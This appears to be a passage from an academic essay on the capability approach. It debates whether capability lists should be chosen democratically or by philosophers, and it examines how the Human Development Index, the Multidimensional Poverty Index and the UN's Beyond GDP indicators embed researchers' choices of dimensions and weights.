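1. A capability list has authority over people only if they chose it democratically.
2. Some votes and meetings are too unfair to count as democratic, so proceduralists need an account of what makes a process fair.
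3. A process is fair only if the participants are equals, at least up to some minimum.
4. Capability theorists think income, happiness and formal rights are poor measures of how people stand relative to one another, so they must measure this equality in capabilities.
5. They must therefore say which capabilities participants need before anyone deliberates.
6. But by the first step, nobody has the authority to choose those capabilities until people have deliberated.

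A proceduralist who accepts every step is arguing in a circle. She could avoid this by rejecting the fourth step and judging democracy by something else, such as equal legal rights to vote and speak. But the woman who lives 200 kilometres from the polling station has those rights. It would be odd for a capability theorist to say that we learn little about this woman's poverty from her legal rights, but that those rights are enough to make her a political equal.

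The circle also appears in practice. In the village of 100 adults, 30 of the 40 women raised their hands for roads instead of safety because their husbands were watching. Anyone who calls that vote unfair already thinks the ability to vote without fear matters, although the villagers never put it on a list. Asking them to vote on whether to add it would not help, because the husbands would be watching that vote too.

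Crocker presupposes much more. Wells notes that Crocker's theory of just deliberation requires rough equality among citizens, and a sufficient level of political liberty, the rule of law and economic functioning for every adult. These requirements settle much of what justice demands before the discussion starts, which Wells thinks defeats Crocker's case for putting democratic theory first. Claassen remarks that "philosophical modesty" about justice requires "philosophical outspokenness" about democracy. Even Byskov, who thinks Claassen's side exaggerates the need for theory, accepts in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017) that proceduralists can benefit from addressing the questions philosophers raise.

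Still, the objection conflates two lists with different purposes. The residents of districts A and B are choosing a list of criteria for comparing their districts. The other list contains the capabilities that make their discussion fair, and it is used to judge that discussion. Sen has always said that different purposes need different lists. His approach is circular only if residents must also choose the criteria for judging their own discussion, because they would then need another fair discussion to choose those, and so on without end.

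A proceduralist can stop the regress by exempting one list from the rule that people must choose their own lists. Claassen will then ask why only that list is exempt. Claassen (2009), in *New Directions for the Capability Approach*, asked Crocker a similar question. If people should choose the list, why shouldn't they also choose whether to measure advantage in capabilities, resources or utility?

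Crocker's argument for community ownership rests on agency and equality, which directly support the capabilities people need to decide things together. These premises do not show whether housing or play should count when a ministry compares two districts. The exemption for participation is therefore not arbitrary, although the reason for it came from a philosopher and not from a vote.

### Political freedom as a demand of justice

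Srinivasan (2007), in *No Democracy without Justice*, finds a related gap in Sen's theory. Sen relies on democracy to settle questions of justice but does not say what justice requires to keep democracy fair and effective. A society could let its poorest members drop out of politics and still call everyone else's decisions public reasoning. Srinivasan wants a fuller account of justice that protects equal political freedom, meaning a real opportunity to take part and not merely civil liberties and political rights.

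Srinivasan and Claassen agree that democracy depends on justice. Claassen uses this point to defend philosophers who write lists, while Srinivasan uses it to ask Sen to protect the democratic process his theory relies on.

Political freedom of this kind is hard to measure. Researchers often treat achievements as evidence of opportunity, but Srinivasan points out that someone can take part effectively and still not get the result she wanted. In the village, safety at home was left off the list both when all 40 women voted for it and when only 10 dared to. The list was the same both times, so a researcher who saw only the list could not tell whether the women had been free to vote as they wished.

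Theorists also disagree about which capabilities political equality requires. Jack Knight and James Johnson criticise Bohman's focus on a minimum level. They emphasise the ability to form authentic preferences, the effective use of cultural resources and, above all, basic cognitive skills. This emphasis on cognitive skills raises a difficulty about residents with cognitive disabilities, who have as much at stake in the criteria as anyone.

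One response, which Taylor (2011) considers in *When to List, Who Should List, and How*, is Tony DeCesare's proposal that education should give people the skills to help make their own local lists. She imagines a society that teaches girls and boys the same skills but regards girls as inferior. The girls would grow up able to deliberate, but custom could still keep them out of the discussion. She adds that many Americans have not treated people with disabilities as equal citizens. Taylor thinks people treated this way need a guaranteed minimum level of participation, and asks how anyone could set one without "even a minimal capabilities list".

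Taylor's example shows that political equality depends on how other people behave as well as on a person's own skills. It also suggests that a community can't always correct an exclusion by discussing it, because the people who would raise it may be the ones excluded from the discussion.

### Reasons to value

Taylor also asks how imposing a democratic process on a society differs from imposing values on it. Sen thinks development should expand people's freedom to live in ways they have "reason to value". Jansson finds a particular value, personal autonomy, in that phrase and argues that Sen's procedure rests on it.

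The word "reason" matters because Sen does not take every preference at face value. A woman in a society that forbids girls' education may say education is worthless because believing this makes her life easier to bear. Sen wants her to examine her view in discussion with people who see the matter from other positions, and then to keep it, revise it or give it up. He does not want to use a list to overrule her.

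Jansson concludes that the purpose of such discussion is to make people autonomous, so that they live by values they have examined for themselves. Sen assumes from the start that this is a good way to live, and that the capabilities it requires are valuable, without establishing either through discussion. Jansson therefore classes him as a perfectionist.

Sen could reply that his account of autonomy is formal, meaning that it does not favour any particular choice. A smoker is autonomous, on such an account, if on reflection she wants to want to smoke. Sen draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who developed this idea of a desire about one's own desires. Jansson answers that even a formal account favours people who examine their values over people who trust their grandmother or a religious text.

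Jansson also thinks a formal account is too weak for Sen's purposes, because people can reflect on and endorse a preference that oppression produced. Jansson's example is a prisoner in the Monty Python film *Life of Brian* who thinks he deserves to be tortured and that the Romans are "just great". To explain what has gone wrong, Sen would have to judge whether the conditions in which the prisoner formed his views were acceptable, and that judgment would not be neutral between ways of living.

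Some people would have a serious objection to living by this ideal because it invites them to examine their values. Byskov repeats Argenton and Rossi's example of a believer who thinks questioning her faith would condemn her to Dante's circle of hell for blasphemers.

Jansson is right that Sen values discussion before any discussion takes place, but this alone does not make him a perfectionist. A person can think everyone accused of a crime should have a trial without thinking that trials make for a good life. Similarly, someone could defend public reasoning because residents owe one another reasons for the rules they impose. That would be a moral commitment about how people treat each other, and the believer could honour it. She could argue for women teachers on the grounds that more families would then send their daughters to school, without mentioning her faith.

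The charge is harder to answer when Sen hopes that discussion will change people's values. He wants the woman who rejects education to think again about her own life, which a fair rule for making public decisions does not require. Sen's theory is therefore perfectionist at least in this respect, though the ideal it promotes is compatible with very different lives.

### Must people have reasons?

The economist Robert Sugden makes a related complaint in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire* (2006), which compares Sen with John Stuart Mill. Both value freedom and know that people's desires can adapt to their circumstances. Sen responds by linking a person's well-being to her freedom to choose what she has reason to desire, and he looks to democracy for a collective judgment about what that is. Mill links well-being to her freedom to act on her own desires, whatever they are, within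 the limits of a fair initial distribution.

As *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011) explains, Sugden fears that society or theorists could use Sen's approach to decide what is best for people and then restrict their liberty. Suppose district A's council holds a fair discussion, concludes that residents have reason to value evening classes but not card games, and closes the card room. A retired labourer who has played there every night for years can say only that he likes cards, and the council may not accept that as a reason.

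*Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* accepts the complaint against a narrow reading of Sen's approach, and Sen would also criticise that reading for leaving too little room for liberty. The complaint has less force against a broader reading. Sugden cites Nussbaum's work as evidence for his fear, but the paper replies that she follows Mill in letting people act on any desire that does not harm others.

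In *‘Reason to Value’* (2019), Khader and Kosko examine perfectionism in the capability approach together with Sen's distinction between the process and opportunity aspects of freedom. The distinction is useful in the card room case. The council cannot decide whether card games deserve public money without judging which opportunities are worth having, but whether it may stop people from playing concerns the process aspect, as in Natasha's case.

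A community can therefore judge that some capabilities matter more than others without claiming the right to force anyone to live accordingly. This answers Sugden's fear about coercion. It does not fully answer the labourer's complaint that his taxes fund evening classes but not his card games, though he would have the same complaint under a philosopher's list that left out recreation.

### A short list for taking part

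If proceduralists need to settle some capabilities in advance, they could settle only those that people need in order to participate. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a starting point in her 1999 article "What is the Point of Equality?". She thinks justice concerns the relations between citizens and aims to end oppression and exploitation. According to Claassen, she thinks people need capabilities in three areas of life: as human beings, as participants in a system of co-operative production, and as citizens of a democratic state. The philosopher John Alexander, whose book Claassen is reviewing, places her midway between Sen and Nussbaum because she specifies these areas, with examples, instead of a complete list.

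A proceduralist could adopt only the capabilities for democratic citizenship and leave the rest to discussion. But people's health and home lives affect their participation in politics, as they affect everything else people do. A resident who is ill, cannot read the agenda or is afraid to walk to the hall will have little influence on the result. All four capabilities in the comparison of districts A and B could therefore belong on a list for participation.

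The list stays short only if its thresholds are modest. To follow a discussion, a resident might need to read a notice or have someone read it to her, but she would not need secondary schooling. She might need safe transport to one meeting, though she could claim much more as an ordinary citizen. Nussbaum's capabilities for play and for a relationship with other species would probably stay off the list.

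Even modest requirements could do harm if officials used them to decide who may take part. In A, 90 per cent of adults have schooling and 40 per cent can move about safely, so between 30 and 40 per cent have both. If only these people could take part, the minority with the least to complain about would choose the criteria for everyone. If officials instead waited until all adults had both capabilities, the discussion might never begin.

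The requirements make more sense as claims on whoever organises the discussion. The organisers could hold meetings in each neighbourhood, explain the figures aloud and collect votes in private. A resident who lacks schooling or safe transport would then have a right to receive help, and nobody could exclude her for lacking them.

### Letting the process repair itself

A community might also begin with an unfair process and then improve it. No philosopher would have to write a complete set of entry conditions, because the participants could discover and change them. Wells defends Sen partly by arguing that democratic politics can improve itself, for example by giving women the vote or passing freedom of information laws.

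India's rural employment law illustrates the idea. Labour movements supported it partly because they expected people with secure work to bargain harder with employers and demand a greater say in politics. They had some reason to expect this, since the law was modelled on an earlier scheme in the state of Maharashtra that had helped bring the rural poor into political life. In a later campaign, labourers might find it easier to campaign for themselves instead of relying on city dwellers.

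This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a community can do nothing legitimate until it is equal. But Claassen's question arises again when a community changes its rules for the worse. Suppose the 60 men in the village vote that only landowners may speak at meetings, and most of the women own no land. The village has used its procedure to change the conditions for taking part in it, just as it would if it had introduced a secret ballot. Anyone who calls the ballot an improvement and the land rule a setback needs a standard that does not depend on how the village voted.

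The village could adopt a rule that later meetings may let more people in but may never shut anyone out. That would protect the women, but no later meeting could revise the rule. Claassen notes that Crocker is instead willing to accept a democratic people's decision to renounce democracy. This is consistent with letting people decide, but people who become adults after the decision would live without a power they never agreed to give up.

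### Admitting the commitment

The remaining option is to admit that public reasoning rests on a moral commitment but deny that this commitment settles everything else. Jansson, who is sympathetic to Sen's procedure, thinks Sen could accept the charge of perfectionism without making his approach less attractive. Jansson objects instead to Sen's claim to be neutral.

Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, reaches a similar view from the opposite starting point. If the capability approach requires governments to promote capabilities for everyone, it cannot treat all capabilities as equally important. It should at least offer criteria for debating which ones to select. For example, a country short of money should build primary schools before schools for ventriloquists.

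Sen could also defend the commitment without appealing to an ideal of how to live. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks democracy and socio-economic justice are similar enough in importance for either to outweigh the other when we compare regimes. In *A Question for Sen about Democracy and Justice*, he nonetheless denies that a theorist should sometimes recommend an undemocratic regime, because theorizing about justice involves presuppositions that such a recommendation would undermine. For instance, a person who offers her fellow citizens arguments about justice seems to treat them as capable of judging the matter, so she would undercut herself by concluding that they should have no say. This kind of argument has little force against a ruler who does not offer arguments.

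Sen could admit that a fair procedure presupposes a list without conceding that it presupposes the evaluation criteria. Suppose a fair discussion in A and B requires some schooling, health, safe movement and a say in the council, and the residents therefore accept all four as criteria. They would still have to choose the weights, which can decide whether A or B ranks first, set thresholds above the minimum needed for taking part, and decide whether to add housing, recreation or anything else.

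This seems the best of the three replies, especially if Sen combines it with a short list for participation. But proceduralists who accept it can no longer reject a list just because a philosopher wrote it. This applies to Nussbaum's list and to Claassen's, which he derives from an idea of agency and which includes political participation. Proceduralists have to explain why the additional items on these lists should wait for public discussion. For play, they can say that people can decide together without having settled how much recreation matters, but this is harder to say about safety at home.

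### King, citizen and investigator

Claassen's other main claim is that proceduralists misunderstand what philosophers do with their lists. He distinguishes a philosopher-king from a philosopher-citizen, a term he takes from the political theorist Michael Walzer. The king thinks that if his theory is true, society may put it into practice and people should obey. The citizen also thinks her theory is true, but she offers it to the public and accepts that it has practical authority only if the public adopts it.

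On this account, Nussbaum is a philosopher-citizen because she leaves each nation to adopt her list through its own politics. A philosopher-investigator is a philosopher-citizen who also studies how people live, so she does not have to rely on her own experience. Claassen takes as his model the work of Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who applied Nussbaum's account empirically.

Claassen goes further, arguing that philosophers who write lists respect democracy more than proceduralists do, because a list gives the public something definite to examine. Sen, he says, leaves public debate "empty-handed". Citizens will soon notice that philosophers disagree, and can use the competing theories to clarify their own positions. In *Making Capability Lists*, Claassen also finds it ironic that a philosopher who draws on actual debates and evidence may attract more political criticism than one who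 does not. This may be because a philosopher who has interviewed people can seem to be speaking for them.

Wells doubts that democracies want complete theories of justice. A few public debates have been highly theoretical, such as those at Philadelphia over the American constitution, but he considers them atypical. He also argues that Sen still gives people capability as a way to judge advantage, and he thinks policymakers and activists have found this more useful than Nussbaum's full theory because it is so flexible.

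Sen also behaves like a philosopher-citizen. In a lecture at the Indian parliament, he praised the country's democracy for preventing famines and called its failure to provide children with literacy and nutrition a great shame. He has written that he never advises governments and prefers to put his suggestions before the public. If he and Nussbaum are both philosopher-citizens, they differ in how much they propose.

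Claassen's distinction is a good defence of Nussbaum's intentions, but whether her list bypasses democracy also depends on the people who use it. A ministry could impose the list on A and B without asking anyone, and the residents would lose the decision even though Nussbaum had only made a proposal.

The distinction also weakens Claassen's dilemma. If Nussbaum may propose ten capabilities without taking the decision away from citizens, Crocker may likewise propose conditions for fair deliberation. Under his principle, he may recommend an account of justice to a community but not impose one. Citizens can adopt his conditions through the imperfect process they already have, just as they could adopt Nussbaum's list.

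Crocker would think a village that silenced its women had decided unfairly, even if the village rejected his conditions. Nussbaum would likewise call a state unjust if it rejected her list. Both think some standards are right whether or not people accept them, and both rely on persuasion to put those standards into practice. Nussbaum has more such standards, and they cover more of life.

### How much theory does fairness need?

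Byskov replies that philosophers such as Claassen overestimate how much theory people need to select capabilities. He thinks the opposition between philosophy and democracy makes the capability approach harder to use. Claassen wants to make philosophers' lists more sensitive to democracy, whereas Byskov would look for ways philosophy can strengthen democratic processes. He later developed a three-stage method for doing this.

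The village example supports Byskov up to a point. The villagers do not need a theory of democracy to recognise that a secret ballot is fairer than a show of hands when women would have to vote in front of husbands they fear. Sen similarly judges injustice by comparing real alternatives, without first describing a perfectly just society. The second step of Claassen's argument is therefore too strong if it means that proceduralists must have a complete account of fairness before anyone can deliberate.

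The villagers would still rely on a judgment about capabilities, because the ballot is fairer only if it matters that women can vote without fear. Other choices need more argument. For example, if the village gives separate meetings of men and women equal weight, people who want a fair process may disagree about whether each woman's vote should count for more than each man's. A philosopher could explain what each rule assumes about equality. Meanwhile, the village could use a secret ballot at its next meeting.

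## How do researchers' own choices shape what is measured?

Suppose the village votes by secret ballot to put safety at home on its list. Someone still has to turn that item into a figure that officials can compare from year to year. Researchers usually do this, whether the list came from a vote or a philosopher, and they make many decisions that the people who chose the list never see.

### From safety at home to a percentage

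An indicator is a quantity that researchers use to track a broader idea. The United Nations' indicator for violence at home is the proportion of women and girls, among those who have ever had a partner, who suffered physical or sexual violence from a current or former partner in the previous 12 months. It leaves out a wife whose husband only threatens her, or one whose mother-in-law beats her.

The wording of survey questions and the interview setting also affect the answers. A woman may say no when an interviewer asks whether her husband abuses her but yes when asked whether he has slapped her, and she may say no to both questions if he is in the room.

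What researchers can measure also depends on which data exist. *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's report on supplementing gross domestic product (GDP) as a measure of progress, recommends this indicator but notes that the data cover nearly 80 per cent of countries and only one year, 2018. The data therefore cannot show whether homes are becoming safer.

A researcher's purpose affects what she looks for. The economist Sabina Alkire (2008), in *Choosing Dimensions*, imagines a poor rural community that believes good cricketers become better workers in the technology industry. A researcher testing that belief would measure cricket skills, and so would a school that taught cricket and wanted to know whether its lessons worked. Neither would be claiming that bad cricketers are poor. Similarly, researchers sometimes collect figures on health and schooling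 because they expect healthy and educated people to make an economy grow. Someone who later measures poverty with those figures is using them for a different purpose.

Alkire also lists the decisions that remain after researchers have chosen which capabilities to assess. They have to find indicators, weight them, compare people with one another, and decide whether to combine everything into one number.

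### Alkire's five methods

Poverty researchers usually talk about dimensions, which are broad areas such as health that may each cover several capabilities. Alkire complains that they seldom explain why they chose their dimensions. Readers cannot tell whether a researcher is claiming that people value these dimensions or simply used the data she had. Alkire finds five methods that researchers use, alone or in combination, to select dimensions.

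| Method | Where the dimensions come from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data or convention | Available statistics, or custom in the field | Nobody asks what people value |
| Normative assumptions | The researcher's own views, or a theory | The assumptions are wrong and nobody gets to challenge them |
| Public consensus | A widely accepted list, such as human rights | The agreement hides conflict, or poor people had no part in it |
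| Deliberative participation | Continuing discussion among the people concerned | Local elites take over, or each place produces a different list |
| Empirical evidence about values | Surveys and studies of behaviour | People cannot object to what the researcher concludes about them |

Choosing what to measure based on the available data is harmless in a purely technical exercise. The economists François Bourguignon and Satya Chakravarty used Brazilian figures on income and education to test a new poverty index, not to advise Brazil on policy. But data availability is a poor basis for guiding policy, because the available data reflect what earlier officials thought worth collecting. In 2007, Oxford researchers examining international poverty data found too little on physical safety, job quality, and people's power to pursue their own goals. Subjects without data are left out of studies, which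 gives officials little reason to start collecting data on them.

Alkire places Nussbaum's list at least partly under normative assumptions, because the public has not debated it as thoroughly as it has debated human rights. If it won that kind of support, the same ten items would fall under public consensus. But such a consensus can be narrow. Heads of state agreed on the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty by 2015. The Sphere project's minimum standards for disaster relief grew out of the experience of aid agencies, so the people who receive the aid were not the ones who agreed to them. Alkire still sees a use for such lists in emergencies, when there is no time to consult people, and in comparisons between countries.

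Psychologists have tried to discover from evidence what people need. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, for example, think well-being depends on competence, autonomy and close relations with others. Alkire would use findings like these in a discussion but not as a substitute for it, since the people in the studies have no chance to argue back. She considers ongoing deliberation ideal where it works well, though it is expensive and hard to do on a large scale.

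Her classification deliberately avoids the question that divides Sen and Nussbaum, which is what ultimately justifies a list. But it shows that their dispute leaves out a common case. Many of the lists researchers use depend a good deal on what data already exist, and neither Sen nor Nussbaum would defend a list on that basis alone.

### What Robeyns asks of researchers

Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, rejects a definitive list of capabilities and proposes five criteria for drawing up a list. She calls her approach procedural, but she does not mean that it requires public reasoning, and a researcher could follow it alone.

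The criterion of explicit formulation requires researchers to state their list of capabilities, discuss it and defend it. This guards against choosing capabilities out of unnoticed habit. Alkire thinks even one short paragraph of explanation would be valuable. But its readers will probably be other researchers, who may have the same habits, and the people being studied are unlikely to see it.

Robeyns also asks for a methodological justification, which means that researchers should explain and defend how they drew up their list. This makes it harder for them to present a convenient choice as a principled one. They can still pick their dimensions first and look for a respectable method afterwards, and even a respectable method can produce a poor list if the wrong people take part.

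Her two-stage rule addresses researchers' tendency to choose capabilities they already have data for. The researcher first draws up an ideal list, ignoring what she can measure, afford or persuade a government to accept. She then cuts it down to a feasible one. In the two districts, the ideal list might contain all four capabilities and the feasible list only schooling and health. The official who started from the ministry's figures would have ended up with the same feasible list, but without a record of what was missing. With that record, researchers can press for better data and restore the missing items when the data arrive. The rule does not correct gaps in the ideal list itself. A researcher who has never thought about safe movement will leave it out at the first stage, and the second stage gives her no reason to add it.

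Robeyns's criterion of exhaustion and non-reduction is meant to catch omissions by requiring the ideal list of capabilities to include everything important. It is partly meant to counter the habits of a discipline. Economists, for instance, are used to studying markets and may forget the unpaid work of cooking and caring for children. But a researcher needs some idea of what is important before she can notice that she has left it out, and she will recheck her list with the same judgment she used to write it.

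Under her remaining criterion, sensitivity to context, a list should be as abstract or as concrete as its purpose requires. A philosopher may write "bodily integrity" where a survey designer would write "walking home after dark". The criterion discourages researchers from copying a list made for another purpose, although they may misjudge a context they know only from outside.

Robeyns used the criteria to make her own list for comparing women and men in Western societies. She found that women were worse off on some dimensions, better off on a few and in a similar position on others. With a shorter list, she could have reached the much simpler conclusion that women were worse off, or that they were better off.

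These rules would improve most published measures, but they cover only the list of capabilities. A researcher could follow all five and still determine the result when she sets the weights and thresholds.

### The Human Development Index

The designers of the Human Development Index wanted a few dimensions that anyone could understand, with comparable figures for most countries. Alkire points out that data alone could not have decided which dimensions to include, since wheat prices are comparable too. The designers also assumed that people everywhere value staying alive, having a basic education and having an income. They stated this assumption openly, so critics could respond to it. The index does well on Robeyns's criterion of explicit formulation but badly on exhaustion, since it omits safety and political freedom. However, its designers never offered it as a complete account of anyone's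 life.

The UN's expert group says equal weights like the index's are transparent and easy to communicate, but "essentially arbitrary", because no theory or evidence shows that a unit of health on the index's scale is worth exactly a unit of education.

Researchers who weight the three scores equally must still choose how to combine them. Until 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) took a simple average. It now multiplies the scores and takes the cube root. Suppose one country scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income, while another scores 0.65 for all three. The first country ranks higher by the simple average (0.70 to 0.65) but lower by the newer formula (about 0.62 to 0.65), because a very low score on one dimension now pulls the result down further. People may reasonably prefer the newer formula, but that preference involves a judgment about how far good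 schools can make up for poverty.

### How the poverty index works

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index takes its three dimensions from the Human Development Index, with living standards in place of income. UNDP publishes it with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre that Alkire directs. She helped design the index, which first appeared in 2010. Its designers wanted to know which deprivations affect the same people, so they needed all the data on each household from a single survey. This ruled out many subjects that few international surveys covered.

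According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent, are poor by this standard. The number had never risen before in the index's history. A UNDP press release, *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026), puts the increase since the previous update at 51.5 million. The new edition includes new surveys from 13 countries, so readers need to know how much of the increase comes from worsening lives and how much from newer information.

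UNDP calculates these figures from ten indicators. Each dimension gets a third of the weight, divided equally among its indicators.

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

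Each indicator has its own threshold. A household is deprived of drinking water if the nearest safe source is at least a 30-minute walk away, round trip. It is deprived in child mortality if a child in the family died in the five years before the survey. UNDP adds up the weights of a household's deprivations and classes everyone in it as poor if the total is at least one third.

Treating the household as a unit can hide deprivation among its members. A household counts as deprived in years of schooling only if none of its older members has completed six years, so a woman who never went to school does not count as deprived if her husband finished primary school. Nussbaum's objection to governments that support the family as a single unit applies here too, though many surveys do not record enough about each person to measure deprivation individually.

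### Two households

One hypothetical household cooks with wood, has no toilet or electricity, fetches water from 40 minutes away and lives in a hut with a dirt floor. It owns a radio and a bicycle, everyone is well nourished, and the children go to school. It lacks five of the six living-standard items. A second household has a solid house with water and power, but one member is undernourished and a child died two years ago. It lacks both health items but no others.

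| | Usual weights (a third each) | Living standards a half, health and education a quarter each |
|---|---|---|
| Household with few services | 5/18, or 0.28: not poor | 5/12, or 0.42: poor |
| Bereaved household | 1/3, or 0.33: poor | 1/4, or 0.25: not poor |

Neither household's circumstances change between the two columns. If health and education share the remaining weight equally, the household with few services counts as poor when living standards have a weight of at least 40 per cent. The bereaved household counts as poor only when that weight is a third (the current weight) or less, so at 35 per cent neither household counts as poor.

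Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the result still depends on how the researcher groups the indicators. Suppose she splits living standards into two dimensions, one for water and sanitation and one for the other four items, and gives each of the four resulting dimensions a weight of a quarter. The household with few services now scores 7/16, or about 0.44, and counts as poor, while the bereaved household scores a quarter and does not. The verdicts have reversed again, although the dimensions are still weighted equally.

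The World Bank publishes a rival measure that treats the two households in much the same way. Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure*, describe its three dimensions: money, education and basic infrastructure. Money carries a third of the weight through a single indicator, income or consumption below $3.00 a day per person, so anyone below that line automatically counts as poor. If neither household is short of money, the one with few services is still poor because it lacks safe water, sanitation and electricity, which together carry another third. The bereaved household scores zero because the measure does not include health.

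A person can be poor by UNDP's measure but not by the World Bank's, or the reverse, without either body having made a mistake. Someone planning electricity lines might prefer the World Bank's measure, and someone planning clinics would need UNDP's.

### From households to countries

UNDP multiplies the proportion of people who are poor by their average deprivation score, so that the index also reflects how poor they are. If four people in a village of ten are poor and each scores one half, the index is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If six people in another village of ten are poor and each scores one third, the index is 0.6 × 1/3, which is also 0.2. The villages have the same index, but a minister who looked only at the proportion of poor people would send help to the second.

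This formula gives governments a reason to help the very poor. If a programme lowers the four people's scores from one half to one third, they all remain poor, but the index for their village falls from 0.2 to about 0.13. But a government gets no credit for helping a household just below the threshold. If the household with few services gained a toilet, clean water and electricity, its score would fall from 5/18 to 2/18, yet the index would not change because UNDP had not counted the household as poor.

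The book chapter *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* argues that a multidimensional poverty index can reflect capability poverty if its designers' value judgments meet certain assumptions. Those assumptions are demanding, because the index includes electricity and cooking fuel, which are means, and Sen distinguished means from what people can do with them. The index also counts an undernourished person as deprived whether he is starving or fasting, although fasting is rare enough among very poor people for the undernourishment figure to be a fair guide.

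### Letting the data choose the weights

Some researchers use statistical methods to try to keep their own opinions out of the weights. The UN's expert group warns that the value judgments remain but become implicit. One common method gives a deprivation more weight when fewer people suffer from it, on the theory that people feel a lack more keenly when their neighbours don't share it. In district A, where 10 per cent of adults lack schooling and 70 per cent lack a say in the council, this method would give the lack of a say less weight than the lack of schooling.

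Other researchers derive weights from people's own preferences. They may ask how satisfied people are with their lives and estimate how much health, income and other things contribute to the answer. One advantage is that this consults the people concerned, at least indirectly, but it also brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. If people who have always been ill say they are content, health will seem to contribute little and get a low weight.

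Experts or members of the public can also discuss the weights directly. The expert group thinks this makes the judgments more explicit and perhaps more legitimate, but cautions that the outcome depends on how the organisers frame the question and whom they listen to. Every method requires judgment, but researchers can show how much their results depend on it by publishing them for a range of weights as well as for the weights they prefer. Sen similarly wants weights, or ranges of weights, to stay open to criticism and to have reasonable public acceptance.

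### The researchers' defence

Researchers have good reason not to let every community design its own measure, because they need comparable figures. UNDP reports that 33 countries have halved their poverty index in less than 15 years, and it could not have known this if each country had used a different list or changed its list every few years. Aid agencies that want to send money where poverty is worst also need a common standard.

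Cost is another reason. A long discussion in every village would cost far more than a few extra questions in a national survey, and researchers would have to repeat it to keep the list current. Many governments do not regularly survey people about safety, trust or satisfaction with public services, and the UN's expert group finds that several existing indicators are two to four years out of date.

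Researchers also worry that the weights could be manipulated. Suppose a government has brought power and water to most of its villages but has done little about hunger and child deaths. If it could choose the weights, it would benefit from giving living standards half the total. Every household like the bereaved one would then drop out of the poverty count, even though children would be eating no better. This kind of manipulation is harder when an outside body fixes the weights in advance.

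The argument from manipulation seems the strongest of the three, but it supports independence from governments, not from the people being assessed. Villagers who have lost children have no interest in hiding the fact. Researchers also have interests of their own. Striking results are easier to publish, and a researcher who tries several sets of weights can report whichever gives the most interesting ranking. The need for comparison supports a common standard but doesn't show who should write it. Cost explains why a measure is short, but it doesn't show that the missing items matter less, and Robeyns's ideal list is useful because it separates cost from importance.

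### How the UN's expert group chose its indicators

A recent attempt to write a common standard began in May 2025, when the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP at the request of member states. Member states wanted a small number of indicators that would be both "country-owned" and "universally applicable", two aims that are in tension. The economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig chaired the group. Its 14 members, most of whom work in economics or official statistics, include a Saudi statistics official and an envoy of Indonesia's president.

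The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Interim Progress Report* (2025) started from Sen's capability approach and proposed seven domains of present well-being: material well-being, health, education, the environment, subjective well-being, social capital and governance. The final report, published in May 2026, has eight, with security separated from governance. It adds peace, human rights and respect for the planet as principles underlying the framework. Its 31 indicators also cover inequality and the resources a country leaves to future generations.

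The group preferred indicators that were relevant to policy, easy to understand and based on agreed international methods. Other central criteria were whether data existed, how many countries they covered and how often they were published. Nearly half of the 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, for which many countries already collect data. In Alkire's terms, the group combined existing data and public consensus with its own assumptions about what matters.

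It also came close to following Robeyns's two stages. It described what it wanted to measure before choosing indicators, and it admitted where the indicators fall short. For example, the group measured social cohesion by the proportion of people who felt lonely for "a lot of the day yesterday", and conceded that cohesion involves more than that. It also included unpaid domestic and care work, which economists have often left out.

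It is harder to explain why none of the final 31 indicators measures people's ability to take part in society's decisions, which the interim report gave as an example of what a governance indicator might cover. The measure of institutional quality is now whether people were satisfied with their last experience of public services, so a government could score well by running efficient offices while ignoring people's views. The group does say that its human rights indicators give only a partial view and need other kinds of monitoring as well. But its dashboard would still leave out a say in the council, the capability that proceduralists care about most.

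### Whom the group consulted

The group held meetings with governments, chief statisticians, civil society organisations, academics and a youth network. Atiq and Bizikova, of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describe a regional event in Asia and the Pacific meant partly to draw on the technical expertise of member states. The group also ran an online consultation in November 2025. The United Nations' *Consultations on Beyond GDP* (2026) says this process reached over 6,000 stakeholders and mentions "hundreds of inputs", which suggests most of those it reached did not reply.

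The United Nations' questionnaire, *Survey* (2025), began well by asking people what progress means to them and which three things every country should measure, before showing them any list. Later it asked them to pick up to three of the seven domains the group had chosen, and then whether anything was missing. The order matters because people who have just read a list of domains tend to think in terms of that list. Several other questions were about the interim report, which few people outside governments, universities and campaigning organisations are likely to have read. Respondents could answer in any of the UN's six official languages, which leaves out the first languages of most rural Indians.

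The questionnaire's last question asked whether governments should set binding national targets for well-being. A Word version still shows two drafters' comments on it. One drafter suggested deleting the question, and the other liked it a lot. Respondents could give an opinion on binding targets only because the second drafter's view prevailed, at least in that version.

The consultation had some effect on the final report, which gives more attention to the environment because people asked for it. They also wanted a small set of indicators that used existing statistics, and many warned against politically sensitive or disputed indicators. This advice makes sense from officials who will have to produce the figures. People with no say in their local council might have advised differently, since the sensitive subjects may be the ones that matter to them.

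The group could not agree on a single headline number to set beside GDP. It described two possibilities, both of which adjust household income for inequality. The broader one also lowers the result when a country does badly in areas such as health. Governments also disagree, with some wanting no headline number, some wanting a few and others wanting one composite index (United Nations, 2026). Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics.

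Talks among member states resumed in November 2026 and are due to lead to a General Assembly resolution. The expert group has asked academics and civil society to keep producing their own analyses of human rights, governance and inequality, because governments may have conflicts of interest in these areas. The same conflicts could affect the talks, since governments are negotiating over indicators that would show their own records.

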